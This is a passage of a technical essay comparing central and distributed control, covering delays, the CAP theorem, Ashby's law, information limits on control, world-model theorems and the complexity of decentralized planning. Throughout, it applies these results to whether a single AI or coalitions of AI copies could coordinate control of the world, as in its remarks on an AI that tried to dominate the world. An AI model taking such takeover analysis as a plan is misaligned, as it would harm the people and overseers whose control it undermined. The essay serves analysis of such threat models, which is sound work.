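Extra measurements can do harm here because the model assumes that every measurement a controller uses arrives with the same delay, which depends on the number of links in the whole design. In the 24-neighbour design, a machine receives the load of the machine next door as late as that of a machine on the far side of the ring, and it uses even its own load with this delay.

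Centralized control would no longer be at a disadvantage if a machine could keep its prompt exchange with its neighbours and add slower readings from further away. The machine could set the gain on the distant readings to zero and copy the local policy exactly, so by the comparison result it could do no worse.

The assumption does fit some networks, such as the wireless channels Ballotta and colleagues have in mind, where total bandwidth is fixed and each additional message slows down the rest. They also mention devices that relay messages from one to the next, but there the nearby readings arrive first, so a machine has no reason to wait for the distant ones before acting. Even on a crowded channel, a designer could give nearby messages priority and send the distant ones rarely. The theorem is therefore a good argument against routing every decision through one slow collection of data, but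 a much weaker argument against having a centre that supplements prompt local control.

All fifty machines minimize the same total variance, so the result concerns where a team should make its decisions. It does not show that the machines should have different owners or goals.

A network's fragility to delay similarly depends on its method of agreement as well as on its hubs, the nodes with very many links that a centralized network tends to have. *Distributed Decision Through Self-Synchronizing Sensor Networks in the Presence of Propagation Delays* (2007) discusses earlier methods by which sensors reach agreement when every link has the same delay. These methods converge only if the delay is below π/(2λ_N), where λ_N is a number that grows with the size of the largest hub. At a gain of 1, λ_N is 4 for a ring of 50 nodes, so the delay must be below about 0.39. For one hub linked to 999 other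 nodes, λ_N is 1,000 and the limit falls to about 0.0016. The paper's own method, which allows a different delay on each link, converges however long the delays are.

### How far away readings matter

Even when messages are instant, a controller may gain little from distant readings. *Distributed Control of Spatially Invariant Systems* (Bamieh, Paganini and Dahleh, 2002) studies systems that obey the same laws at every point, such as a long uniform metal bar with heaters and thermometers all along it. The best central policy sets each heater by a weighted sum of all the temperatures, and the paper proves that the weights fall off exponentially with distance from the heater.

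For the bar, the weights shrink over a characteristic length of √2 · √c / q^(1/4), where c measures how easily heat spreads and q is the penalty on temperature errors relative to the penalty on heating. If q rises sixteenfold, this length halves. When the penalty on heating is relatively low, each heater can correct its own stretch of bar at once, and what happens elsewhere hardly matters. As that penalty rises, the heaters have to share the work and need readings from further away. Bamieh and his co-authors suggest that weak actuators may in general need more distant sensors.

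Since the far-off weights are tiny, an engineer can turn a central policy into a local one by setting the weights to zero beyond some distance, with little loss. The paper also proves that for such uniform systems every location can use the same rule without any loss.

Shin, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems*, give a bound for irregular networks, with the heating of a large building as one of their examples. Each controller uses the best central policy but ignores all readings from more than κ hops away. If κ is large enough to keep the system stable, then

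cost(κ hops) − cost(central) ≤ Γ δ^κ × (size of the initial disturbance)²,

where Γ is a constant and δ is less than 1. If δ were one half, for example, ten more hops would shrink the bound about a thousandfold.

A distant room has only a small effect on a valve because the controllers in between will deal with most of the disturbance before it gets there. Shin and colleagues reject the explanation that the effect is small because heat takes a long time to arrive. The central policy looks ahead, so a cold room at one end of the building can affect the valve at the other end immediately.

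The bound therefore depends on having adequate controllers and sensors throughout the network. If the system is barely controllable, δ is close to 1 and distant readings matter almost as much as near ones. The number of nodes at a given distance must also grow more slowly than exponentially as the distance increases. Rooms on a floor plan satisfy this, but a tree where each node has ten others below it has a thousand nodes three levels down, and many small effects could add up. *On the Optimal Control of Network LQR with Spatially-Exponential Decaying Structure* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with slightly slower decay, and the rate worsens slowly as the number of agents grows.

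Both near-optimality results compare local policies with a central policy that gets its readings instantly, so they limit how much pooling the readings could help even without delay. When the readings reach the center late, central control has a smaller advantage, and local control may perform better.

Delay also changes which readings are useful. *The Role of Communication Delays in the Optimal Control of Spatially Invariant Systems* (Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that when every reading is late by the same amount, the best weights become smaller and flatter. For a bar that also leaks heat, with a leak rate of 1 and a heavy penalty on heating, a delay of 0.5 reduces the weight on a heater's own location by 68%. In the paper's example, the range of readings worth keeping roughly doubles. This happens because heat spreads during the delay. Some of the heat now at one point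 was elsewhere when the thermometers took their readings, so readings from either side help to estimate the present temperature there.

This result differs from the one for the ring of fifty machines, where delay was a reason to use fewer links. Each link in the ring lengthens the delay, while the delay in the bar is the same however many readings are used. Neither model covers what is probably the most common case in practice, where each controller gets a prompt reading of its own surroundings and late ones from further away.

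### When local feedback fails

*Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) shows that local control can fail badly in a large formation, even though the results on decay could suggest that it is nearly always good enough. The paper considers vehicles meant to keep fixed distances from one another while random disturbances push them around. Each vehicle measures only its position relative to a few neighbours. In a long single-file convoy, the gaps between neighbours stay close to their targets, but the convoy as a whole slowly stretches and contracts.

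The ring of machines shows why. Suppose messages are instant, each machine compares itself with its two neighbours, and the gain is 1. The variance of the difference between neighbours is then about 0.5, however many machines there are. But the variance of a machine's difference from the average of the whole ring is about N/24 for N machines, which is 2.1 for 50 machines and 208 for 5,000. In a large ring, comparisons between neighbours therefore show close agreement even when opposite sides have drifted far apart.

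The problem shrinks as the number of spatial dimensions rises, because many more routes connect neighbours in a grid. Bamieh and colleagues find that under certain conditions a formation needs three dimensions to hold together with local feedback alone. The best response to delay also depends on dimension. Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues cite a proof by Vanka, Gupta and Haenggi that, for a protocol in which delay grows with communication range, all-to-all exchange is best on a ring and neighbour-only exchange is best on grids of two or more dimensions.

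Shin and colleagues' bound is consistent with this failure because their controllers measure their own states against a common reference. A thermostat set to 20 °C can detect that its room is too cold without data from any other thermostat, whereas a vehicle that measures only the gaps to its neighbours cannot detect that the whole front half of the convoy has drifted. If each machine in the ring also corrected its own deviation from the target load with a gain of 0.1, every wave would have a λ of at least 0.1, and the variance could not exceed 5 for a ring of any size.

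Convoy engineers have long known a version of this remedy, which is to broadcast the leader's position to every vehicle. A large team may thus need some shared information even if its members make all their decisions locally, though this can be as little as one number for everyone.

### Broken links

A broken link is like a delay with no known end. In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer had conjectured two years earlier. According to the theorem, a system that stores data at several sites cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. *Consistency* means that anyone who reads a value gets the latest one written, as if there were only one copy. *Availability* means that every request to a working site eventually gets an answer. *Partition tolerance* means that the system keeps its guarantees even when the network loses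 all messages between some of its sites.

The proof needs only two sites. Suppose A and B both store the value 0, and the link between them fails. Someone then writes 1 at A. If the system is available, A must accept the write even though it cannot reach B. When someone later reads from B, B must also answer. B has received no message from A, so it is in the same state as if nobody had written anything, and it can only return the outdated value 0.

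A site cannot avoid the problem by first checking whether the link works, because without a known limit on delays it cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch showed that the theorem still holds when delays have a known limit, but a system can then confine outdated answers to periods around an actual loss of messages.

For an AI that runs at many sites, the theorem applies to any decision on which the sites must agree. Suppose two sites share a budget of $100 million, and each finds a use for all of it while the link between them is down. A site that waits for the link to return gives up availability. If both sites spend, they have committed the same money twice and given up consistency. This is true even though they have the same goal and run the same program, because neither knows what the other has found or done.

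An agent can still prepare for such failures. It might give each of two sites $50 million to spend as it likes. Neither then needs to consult the other until its share runs out, but neither can fund a $100 million project by itself. The agent might also require a majority for spending. If five sites then split into groups of three and two, the three can carry on but the two must stop. As with the staircase policies, copies of one program could have such rules from the start.

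The theorem is also a worst-case result. It does not show how often links fail or how much harm a failure does, and a system can be both consistent and available while its links work. In practice, however, a message that arrives after a decision is due is no better than a lost one. An agent whose sites are far apart and must react within milliseconds therefore has to choose between consistency and availability all the time.

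### Errors in messages

Messages can also arrive on time but be wrong. Veetil (2017) simulated this in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* with a sorting problem. Each of n agents has a different number from 1 to n, and the agents start in random order and have to line up from lowest to highest. In the centralized version, every agent reports its number once to a coordinator, who puts the agent in the matching place, or in the nearest empty place if that one is taken. In the decentralized version, n random pairs of neighbours compare numbers at each step and swap places if they seem to be in the wrong order. With some probability an agent reports a random number instead of its own.

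Veetil ran about two million simulations, with error rates from 0 to 100%. The coordinator always finished in one step. The decentralized version ran for 1,000 steps. When there were errors, it did better on average and its results varied less. The more agents there were, the more steps it needed to overtake the coordinator.

The centralized version did worse because one mistake could displace many agents. If agent 3 claims to be 5 and takes place 5, agent 5 has to move, perhaps to place 7, and then agent 7 has to move too. In the decentralized version, a false report leads to one wrong swap between neighbours, which later comparisons can reverse. Veetil compares this with two ways of sending the number 80. In binary it is 1010000, and an error in the first digit turns it into 16. If the sender instead transmits 80 pulses and one is lost, the receiver still counts 79.

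But the decentralized version gets more information. Over 1,000 steps, an agent in that version reports its number about 2,000 times, while the coordinator in the centralized version hears from each agent once. If the error rate were 10% and each agent reported to the coordinator five times, the most common answer would be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. With 2,000 reports from each agent, the coordinator would make practically no mistakes. So the robustness in this simulation comes largely from repetition, which a central system can also use. The coordinator's speed also depends partly on the assumption that it can take in and process any number of reports in a single step.

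The simulation is better evidence about a central system that acts on a single unchecked report. Such a system is fast, and Veetil suggests this is why countries centralize in wartime and cities usually have one fire department. But a small error in one place can spread through the whole plan.

### Delays on a planetary scale

The speed of light sets a minimum delay for any system spread over the Earth. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 km, halfway round the planet, so a message and its reply take at least 133 milliseconds over that distance. In optical fibre, the one-way trip takes about 100 milliseconds. Light can cross a 100-metre data centre in a third of a microsecond, 1/200,000 of the time it takes to travel halfway round the planet.

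A signal takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the planet, a delay people barely notice. To a mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human one, it would feel like 67 seconds, and a message and its reply would take over two minutes. A signal to Mars takes between about 3 and 22 minutes, which would feel like 2 to 15 days. Because such a mind would wait so long for replies, it would have reason to let distant copies of itself act without asking.

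But running faster does not speed up the system under control. Ballotta, Arbelaiz and colleagues show that simple delayed feedback can stabilize a system whose errors grow at rate a only if a times the delay is less than 1, so the errors must take longer than about 0.69 times the delay to double. With a round trip of 133 milliseconds, a controller on the opposite side of the Earth could in principle stabilize anything whose errors double in more than about 92 milliseconds, if its link also met the minimum data rate that an unstable system requires. Factories, armies and national economies change far more slowly. Delays of this size would matter mainly against other fast machines, for example during a cyberattack, when a distant centre might learn of a move only after several more had followed.

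## Limits that bind every controller

Delay favours the controller nearest to the system. Other limits apply at any distance and to any level of intelligence, and sceptics sometimes cite them as reasons why no AI could control the world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also points out that an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent. But such a limit matters to the comparison between one agent and many only if it constrains one more than the other.

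### Disturbances and responses

The best-known limit is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). *Variety* is the number of different states something can take. Under this law, a controller can cancel the effects of many different disturbances only if it has many different responses.

Suppose outside heat would raise a room's temperature 0 to 5 °C above its target, in whole degrees. The air conditioner has three settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 2 or 4 °C. The table shows how far from the target the room ends up.

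| Heat from outside | Cool by 0 | Cool by 2 | Cool by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A controller that knows the disturbance can use the first setting for the top two rows, the second for the middle two and the third for the bottom two. The room then always ends up at the target or 1 °C above it. No policy can leave fewer than two results, because the six entries in each column are all different. Each setting therefore gives a particular result for at most one disturbance, so three settings can give that result for at most three of the six disturbances.

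If we measure variety in bits, by taking logarithms to base 2, the division of six by three becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in this form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Here E stands for the results, D for the disturbances and R for the responses. In the example, 2.58 − 1.58 leaves 1 bit, or two results. K is the variety that passive buffering removes before the controller acts. If thicker walls reduced the six disturbances to three different effects, K would be 1 bit, and a controller with three suitable settings could remove all the variation.

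E covers only the variables that the controller has to keep steady, so a controller of the world does not need a separate response for everything that can happen in the world. If an error of 1 °C does no harm, three settings are enough, and a disturbance that never affects the temperature needs no response. The number of possible responses also grows quickly as equipment is added. Ten air conditioners with three settings each have 59,049 joint settings, whether one computer or ten thermostats operate them, so the law does not favour many controllers over one with the same equipment. In a contest, each side's moves are disturbances for the other, and the advantage goes to the side with more useful responses, which may be a coalition or a single agent.

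### What a reading is worth

A controller with enough responses still has to pick the right one. Principia Cybernetica Web lists a second interpretation of Ashby's law, in which the available information limits how much appropriate selection a controller can make. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a theorem of this kind. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

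H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch whose position is certain has an entropy of 0.

*Open-loop* control uses no readings, like a heater on a timer, while *closed-loop* control does. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where each ΔH is the largest decrease in the system's entropy that the controller can achieve. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the average number of bits that the readings supply. Each bit that a controller gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best blind policy removes.

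Suppose the controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. Without a reading, the entropy stays at 1 bit whichever it does. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits of information. If the controller flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "on", the switch ends up off 90% of the time. Its entropy falls to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits, which is the most the bound allows.

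The improvement can also be smaller. A second, independent sensor of the same quality would raise the information to 0.74 bits. But when the two sensors disagreed, the controller could only guess, so the switch would still end up off nine times out of ten.

A lever that turned the switch off from either position would remove the whole bit without any reading. As in Ashby's buffering, several starting points lead to one result. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the controller or its surroundings must then rise by at least as much as the switch's entropy falls. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment of the theorem, adds that the open-loop term has to be the largest decrease possible across all starting distributions, because a reading changes the distribution that the action starts from.

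The proof doesn't depend on the number of controllers. For a team, C stands for everything its members observe between them. A thousand copies of an AI that all read the same sensor have only one sensor's worth of information, and members with different readings may fall short of the bound because they can't combine those readings. The bound also concerns only the spread of results, so a controller that always left the switch in the wrong position would still reduce the switch's entropy to zero.

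### How much of the world a controller must model

Neither result shows what a controller has to know about the system. The title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to answer this, and readers can easily take it to mean that a controller needs an internal copy of whatever it controls. On that reading, an AI in control of the world would have to be as complex as the world.

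Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. In their setting, an event in the system and a response from the regulator together determine an outcome, and the regulator is successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. All the responses a successful regulator uses for one event must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by choosing the response with the more common outcome slightly more often, but the entropy is already at its minimum. The regulator can therefore drop all but one response to each event without changing the outcomes, which leaves a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

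A fixed rule may contain very little knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a rule could assign the same response to every event. A lever that always turns a switch off would then count as a model of the switch. Conant and Ashby allow that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), their theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

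*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every successful controller, but it uses "model" in a looser sense. An observer first chooses which conditions count as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C, and then lists combinations of controller state and environment state from which the conditions will stay good indefinitely. The controller's "beliefs" in a given state are the environment states paired with that state on the list. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as readings arrive.

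The theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one "belief" that never changes. They conclude that a model may be trivial, so a controller's success at one task is poor evidence that its model is detailed.

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, get a stronger conclusion by assuming a more capable agent. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and its laws do not change. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then recover every such P with an error of at most

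√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. One is for an action to succeed at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is for it to succeed more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal, and a competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve. The value of k at which its choice switches, divided by the number of attempts, is close to P.

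If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events. Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals in the next step need not know any of the probabilities, even roughly.

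*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. The extension holds when the agent's goals concern the true state of the environment. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it need not know that state.

Pursuing a single goal takes much less knowledge of the environment than pursuing a wide range of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that if all possible environments with n states and m actions are equally likely, the best fixed policy for one reward function carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. There are mⁿ fixed policies. Exchanging the effects of some actions turns any environment where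 one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible next states whose probabilities add up to 1. Writing down even one of these probabilities precisely could take more than 46 bits.

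*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives a simple example of what an agent can leave out. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, the value of each square depends only on its distance from the exit, so mazes with different walls can have identical values. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes how MuZero, a game-playing program, and similar programs keep a compressed state with the details that matter for the task, with less emphasis on reconstructing every pixel.

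More goals leave less room for such shortcuts, and sometimes a few are enough. In one simulated control task, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* found that agents with four goals learned an accurate model, even of variables that never directly affected their rewards.

A controller has to model the variables it cares about and whatever affects them, and it can ignore the rest. An AI that tried to dominate the world would still have to model a great deal, because it would have many goals over long periods. Richens and colleagues point out that complex, open systems are hard to learn from limited data. Where an agent has no good model, it has to learn as it goes, and it can learn no faster than it can interact with the world. But a coalition with the same goals would need the same knowledge. Its members could divide the modeling among themselves, and so could copies of one AI.

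### Forecasting and steering chaos

Even an accurate model does not guarantee a long forecast. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. Touchette and Lloyd discuss a standard example, the logistic map:

x(t+1) = r · x(t) · (1 − x(t)).

Suppose r is 4 and the true starting value is 0.300, but an observer measures it as 0.301. After four steps the true value is 0.022 and the forecast is 0.018. After seven steps they are 0.872 and 0.765, and after eight they are 0.448 and 0.719.

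An error grows on average by a factor of 2^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. For this map λ is 1 when r is 4, so errors typically double at each step. An initial error e therefore reaches 0.1 after about log₂(0.1/e) steps. This is about 7 steps if the first measurement is accurate to a thousandth, 17 if to a millionth and 27 if to a billionth. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds only about ten steps to the forecast.

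This also limits how much pooling data can help. Averaging 1,000 independent readings of equal quality makes the error about 32 times smaller, which extends the forecast by five steps. A central AI and a coalition whose members shared their data would both gain those five steps.

A system that nobody can forecast for long may still be easy to control. The same map has a fixed point at 0.75, so x stays there if it starts there exactly. Any small deviation doubles and changes sign at each step. From 0.751, the next value would be about 0.748, but a controller that raises r from 4 to 4.011 for one step brings x back almost exactly to 0.75.

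Ott, Grebogi and Yorke devised a method that waits until x comes close to the target and then makes small corrections of this kind. The controller only has to predict x one step ahead, so it can hold x near 0.75 for as long as the readings continue. Touchette and Lloyd analyse this method and show that the controller must gather at least λ bits per step to hold x there.

Such control needs timely measurements and something to adjust. An irreversible choice, like whether to start a war, leaves much less room for correction and depends more on the forecast. Poor long-range prediction would therefore reduce an AI's advantage mainly in such choices, and a coalition would face the same difficulty.

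### Data rates at a single link

For linear systems, the *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum number of bits that a controller needs. Suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where |a| is greater than 1, so that x runs away from zero unless the action u corrects it. A sensor sends the controller R bits per step. The controller can bring x to zero and keep it there only if R is greater than log₂|a|.

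With a = 2, the minimum is 1 bit per step. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. With R bits, the sensor can tell it which of 2ᴿ equal parts of the interval contains x. The controller can then move that part so that its centre is at zero, but it can't make the part any shorter, and the system doubles its length. If disturbances add a further w to the uncertainty, the new length is

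2L/2ᴿ + w.

At 1 bit per step, the uncertainty after each step is L + w, so it grows without limit. At 2 bits, it is L/2 + w, so it settles at 2w over time.

These minimum rates are low. A system whose errors double every 92 milliseconds, roughly the fastest that a controller on the opposite side of the Earth could stabilize, needs only about 11 bits per second. The first part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that a noisy link also needs a capacity of at least log₂|a|. But noise makes control less reliable. On many noisy links, the probability of a large error falls only as a power of its size, far more slowly than under a bell curve, so the system will occasionally stray a long way.

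If a system has several variables, their demands add up. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the minimum as the sum of the logarithms of the unstable growth factors, which are those larger than 1 in size. A variable that settles down by itself adds nothing, because, as *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes, the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable factors. (Nonlinear systems are more complicated, since it may take a different rate to keep them near a point than to keep them within a wider region.)

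Each of 1,000 independent copies of the system with a = 2 needs more than 1 bit per step. If one computer controls them all through a single link, that link must carry more than 1,000 bits per step. If each copy instead has its own controller nearby, the total is the same, but each local link needs to carry only slightly more than 1 bit per step. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the shared link must reliably carry a further stream of messages for each unstable factor.

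The limit on total bandwidth at one point therefore constrains central control in particular. Requisite variety, the information bound, the need for a model and the growth of errors in chaotic systems constrain a coalition as much as a single agent with the same sensors and equipment.

Bandwidth becomes a serious obstacle only when a system is very large or its messages carry unneeded data. If a step lasts a millisecond, the 1,000 copies need about 1 megabit per second, less than an ordinary home connection can carry. Ten billion copies would need about 10 terabits per second, which is within the capacity of a modern undersea cable. These figures assume that every message contains only what the controller needs. Ten billion cameras each sending video at 5 megabits per second would produce 50,000 terabits per second, so a centre would have to let local devices select which data to send.

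A centre can reduce its load further by leaving fast corrections to local controllers. Suppose the local controllers reduce each copy's growth factor from 2 to one half. The copies are then stable without messages from the centre, which only has to change their targets occasionally. If it sends each copy a new 10-bit target every 1,000 steps, its link carries an average of 10 bits per step, where it previously needed more than 1,000. An AI with a single goal or a coalition could divide control this way, but the coalition's members would first have to agree on the targets.

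## The cost of computing and communicating a plan

Before a centre can send out targets, it has to work out which ones are best. The comparison result assumes that the central controller finds its best policy, however long the search takes. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve the hardest case grows with the length of the problem's description. A problem is in the class P if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. Computers can often handle that growth. If the time doubles whenever the description gets one item longer, the problem soon takes too long for even the fastest computer.

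### From one planner to a team

The simplest standard model of planning over time is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has finite sets of states and actions. One table gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Another gives the reward R(s, a, s′), which is a cost with the sign reversed. The agent sees the state at every step and chooses actions to maximize the expected total reward over T steps.

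It can find the best policy by working backwards. Let Vₜ(s) be the most it can expect to earn from state s with t steps left. Then V₀(s) is 0, and

Vₜ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + Vₜ(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, this takes 50 × 100 × 5 × 100, or 2.5 million, small calculations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Planning in an MDP is in P.

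In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, so its policy must assign an action to every history of observations it might have. The agent can summarize a history as a *belief*, a list of the probabilities of all the states, and update it after each observation. It can then plan from beliefs as it would from states, but the number of beliefs it might reach can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that PSPACE contains problems that take more than polynomial time.

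A *decentralized* POMDP (Dec-POMDP) is the same model with several agents, who share one reward but each have their own observations and choose their own actions. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP is complete for a much larger class called NEXP. This class contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, though finding a solution may take far longer. The result holds even with only two agents, fewer steps than states, and observations that together reveal the state exactly.

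Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Unlike many claims that a problem is intractable, this one doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

### Why separate information makes the search harder

Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, and makes five decisions, the first before it has observed anything. A policy must specify an action for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible observation histories, so there are 2³¹ policies, about two billion. With ten decisions, there are 1,023 histories and about 10³⁰⁸ policies. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the general count as |A| raised to the power |Ω|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| is the number of observations.

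A single agent has just as many policies but doesn't have to compare them one by one. Given its belief, its best action doesn't depend on what it would have done after a different history, so it can choose an action for each history separately.

In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014) point out that the members of a team generally have no common estimate of the state, and that each is uncertain about what the others have observed and believe. A member's next action depends on a history its partner hasn't seen and on the action its policy assigns to that history. If a designer changes one entry in one member's policy, the best entries in its partner's policy may change for many histories at once, and those changes may in turn affect the best entries in the first member's policy.

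The proof by Bernstein, Givan and their co-authors uses this. It starts from the puzzle of deciding whether a square floor can be completely covered with tiles of given types, following rules about which types may lie next to each other. A short description can specify an enormous floor, since a 40-digit binary number is enough to give a side length of a trillion squares. The puzzle was already known to be NEXP-complete.

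The proof turns the puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team is penalized if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, or if the squares are neighbours and the tiles break a rule. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both follow one arrangement that works for the entire floor. Deciding whether a perfect policy exists is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

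If the agents could tell each other their squares, the job would be easy, because they would only have to find two tiles that fit together and could ignore the rest of the floor.

### What free messages change

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) extends the Dec-POMDP by letting the agents send messages before they act. If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, the team can do no better than to have every agent always report everything it observes. The proof resembles that of the comparison result. An agent that has all the observations can work out which messages it would have received under any other communication policy, and act as it would have acted then. The team can therefore plan as a single agent that observes everything the separate agents observe and chooses all their actions.

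| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| Together they see the whole state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Together they see part of the state | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody sees anything | NP | NP | NP |

In the middle column, messages can have any cost, and the problem is as hard as it is without messages. The designer has to decide which messages are worth sending as well as which actions to take.

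These classes measure how hard it is to find the best policy, not how good that policy is. Switching off every sensor moves a team's planning problem from NEXP down to the smaller class NP, but the team would act blindly and probably earn much less reward.

*Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) considers two agents who each see a whole number from 1 to N and then make a single choice among M actions. A table gives the cost of every combination of numbers and actions. An agent who saw both numbers could look up the lowest-cost pair of actions. For N = 100 and M = 4, the table has 160,000 entries. But each agent sees only its own number, so it needs a rule that assigns an action to each of the 100 possible numbers, and there are about 10⁶⁰ such rules.

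Deciding whether some pair of rules avoids all cost is NP-complete, even with only four actions and every cost either 0 or 1. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, but most theorists believe that finding one takes longer. The two power stations' problem was easier because their cost was bowl-shaped, while the costs in a table can follow any pattern. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also prove that a whole-number version of Witsenhausen's counterexample is NP-complete, which helps explain why specialists had so little success with it.

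Adding a centre doesn't help much if it receives too little information. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (1985) includes a case where two sensors each send one bit to a central processor, which has to choose between two hypotheses. Its results suggest that "optimality may be an elusive goal".

The complexity results so far favour centralized control. An AI that could pool all its copies' observations with no communication overhead would have a much easier kind of planning problem than one whose copies had to act on separate information.

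### Twenty subsystems

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* also qualifies that advantage. Planning in an MDP takes time polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states may be impractically large.

Suppose a factory has 20 machines, each of which can be in any of 10 states. The factory then has 10²⁰ joint states, one for each combination of machine states. Storing one 8-byte value for each would take 800 million terabytes. If each machine also has 5 possible actions, the factory has 5²⁰ joint actions, or about 10¹⁴. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second could process every joint state once in 100 seconds, but would need about 300 million years to process every joint action once in every joint state. A 21st machine would multiply the number of joint states by 10 and the number of joint actions by 5.

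If the machines don't affect one another, none of this is needed, because each can be planned for separately. Each machine's MDP has 10 states and 5 actions, so planning takes 500 small calculations per step, or 10,000 for all twenty. Goldman and Zilberstein note that combining the separate solutions solves the whole problem when the parts are fully independent and the total reward is the sum of the separate rewards.

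Real machines affect one another, but separate planning still comes close to the optimum if the effect is small. Suppose each machine's state depends only on its own past and actions, and its controller can see that state. The total reward is the sum of the machines' own rewards plus an interaction term, which might represent two machines drawing power at once. Let the size of this term be at most ε in every step, and let each local planner ignore it.

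Ignoring the interaction changes any policy's total reward over T steps by at most εT. The local plan maximizes this simplified reward, but its true reward may be up to εT lower than its simplified reward, and the best central plan's may be up to εT higher. The local plan therefore falls short of the best central plan by at most 2εT. If the factory earns about 20 points a step and the interaction never changes this by more than 0.1, planning each machine separately loses at most 0.2 points a step on average, or about 1%.

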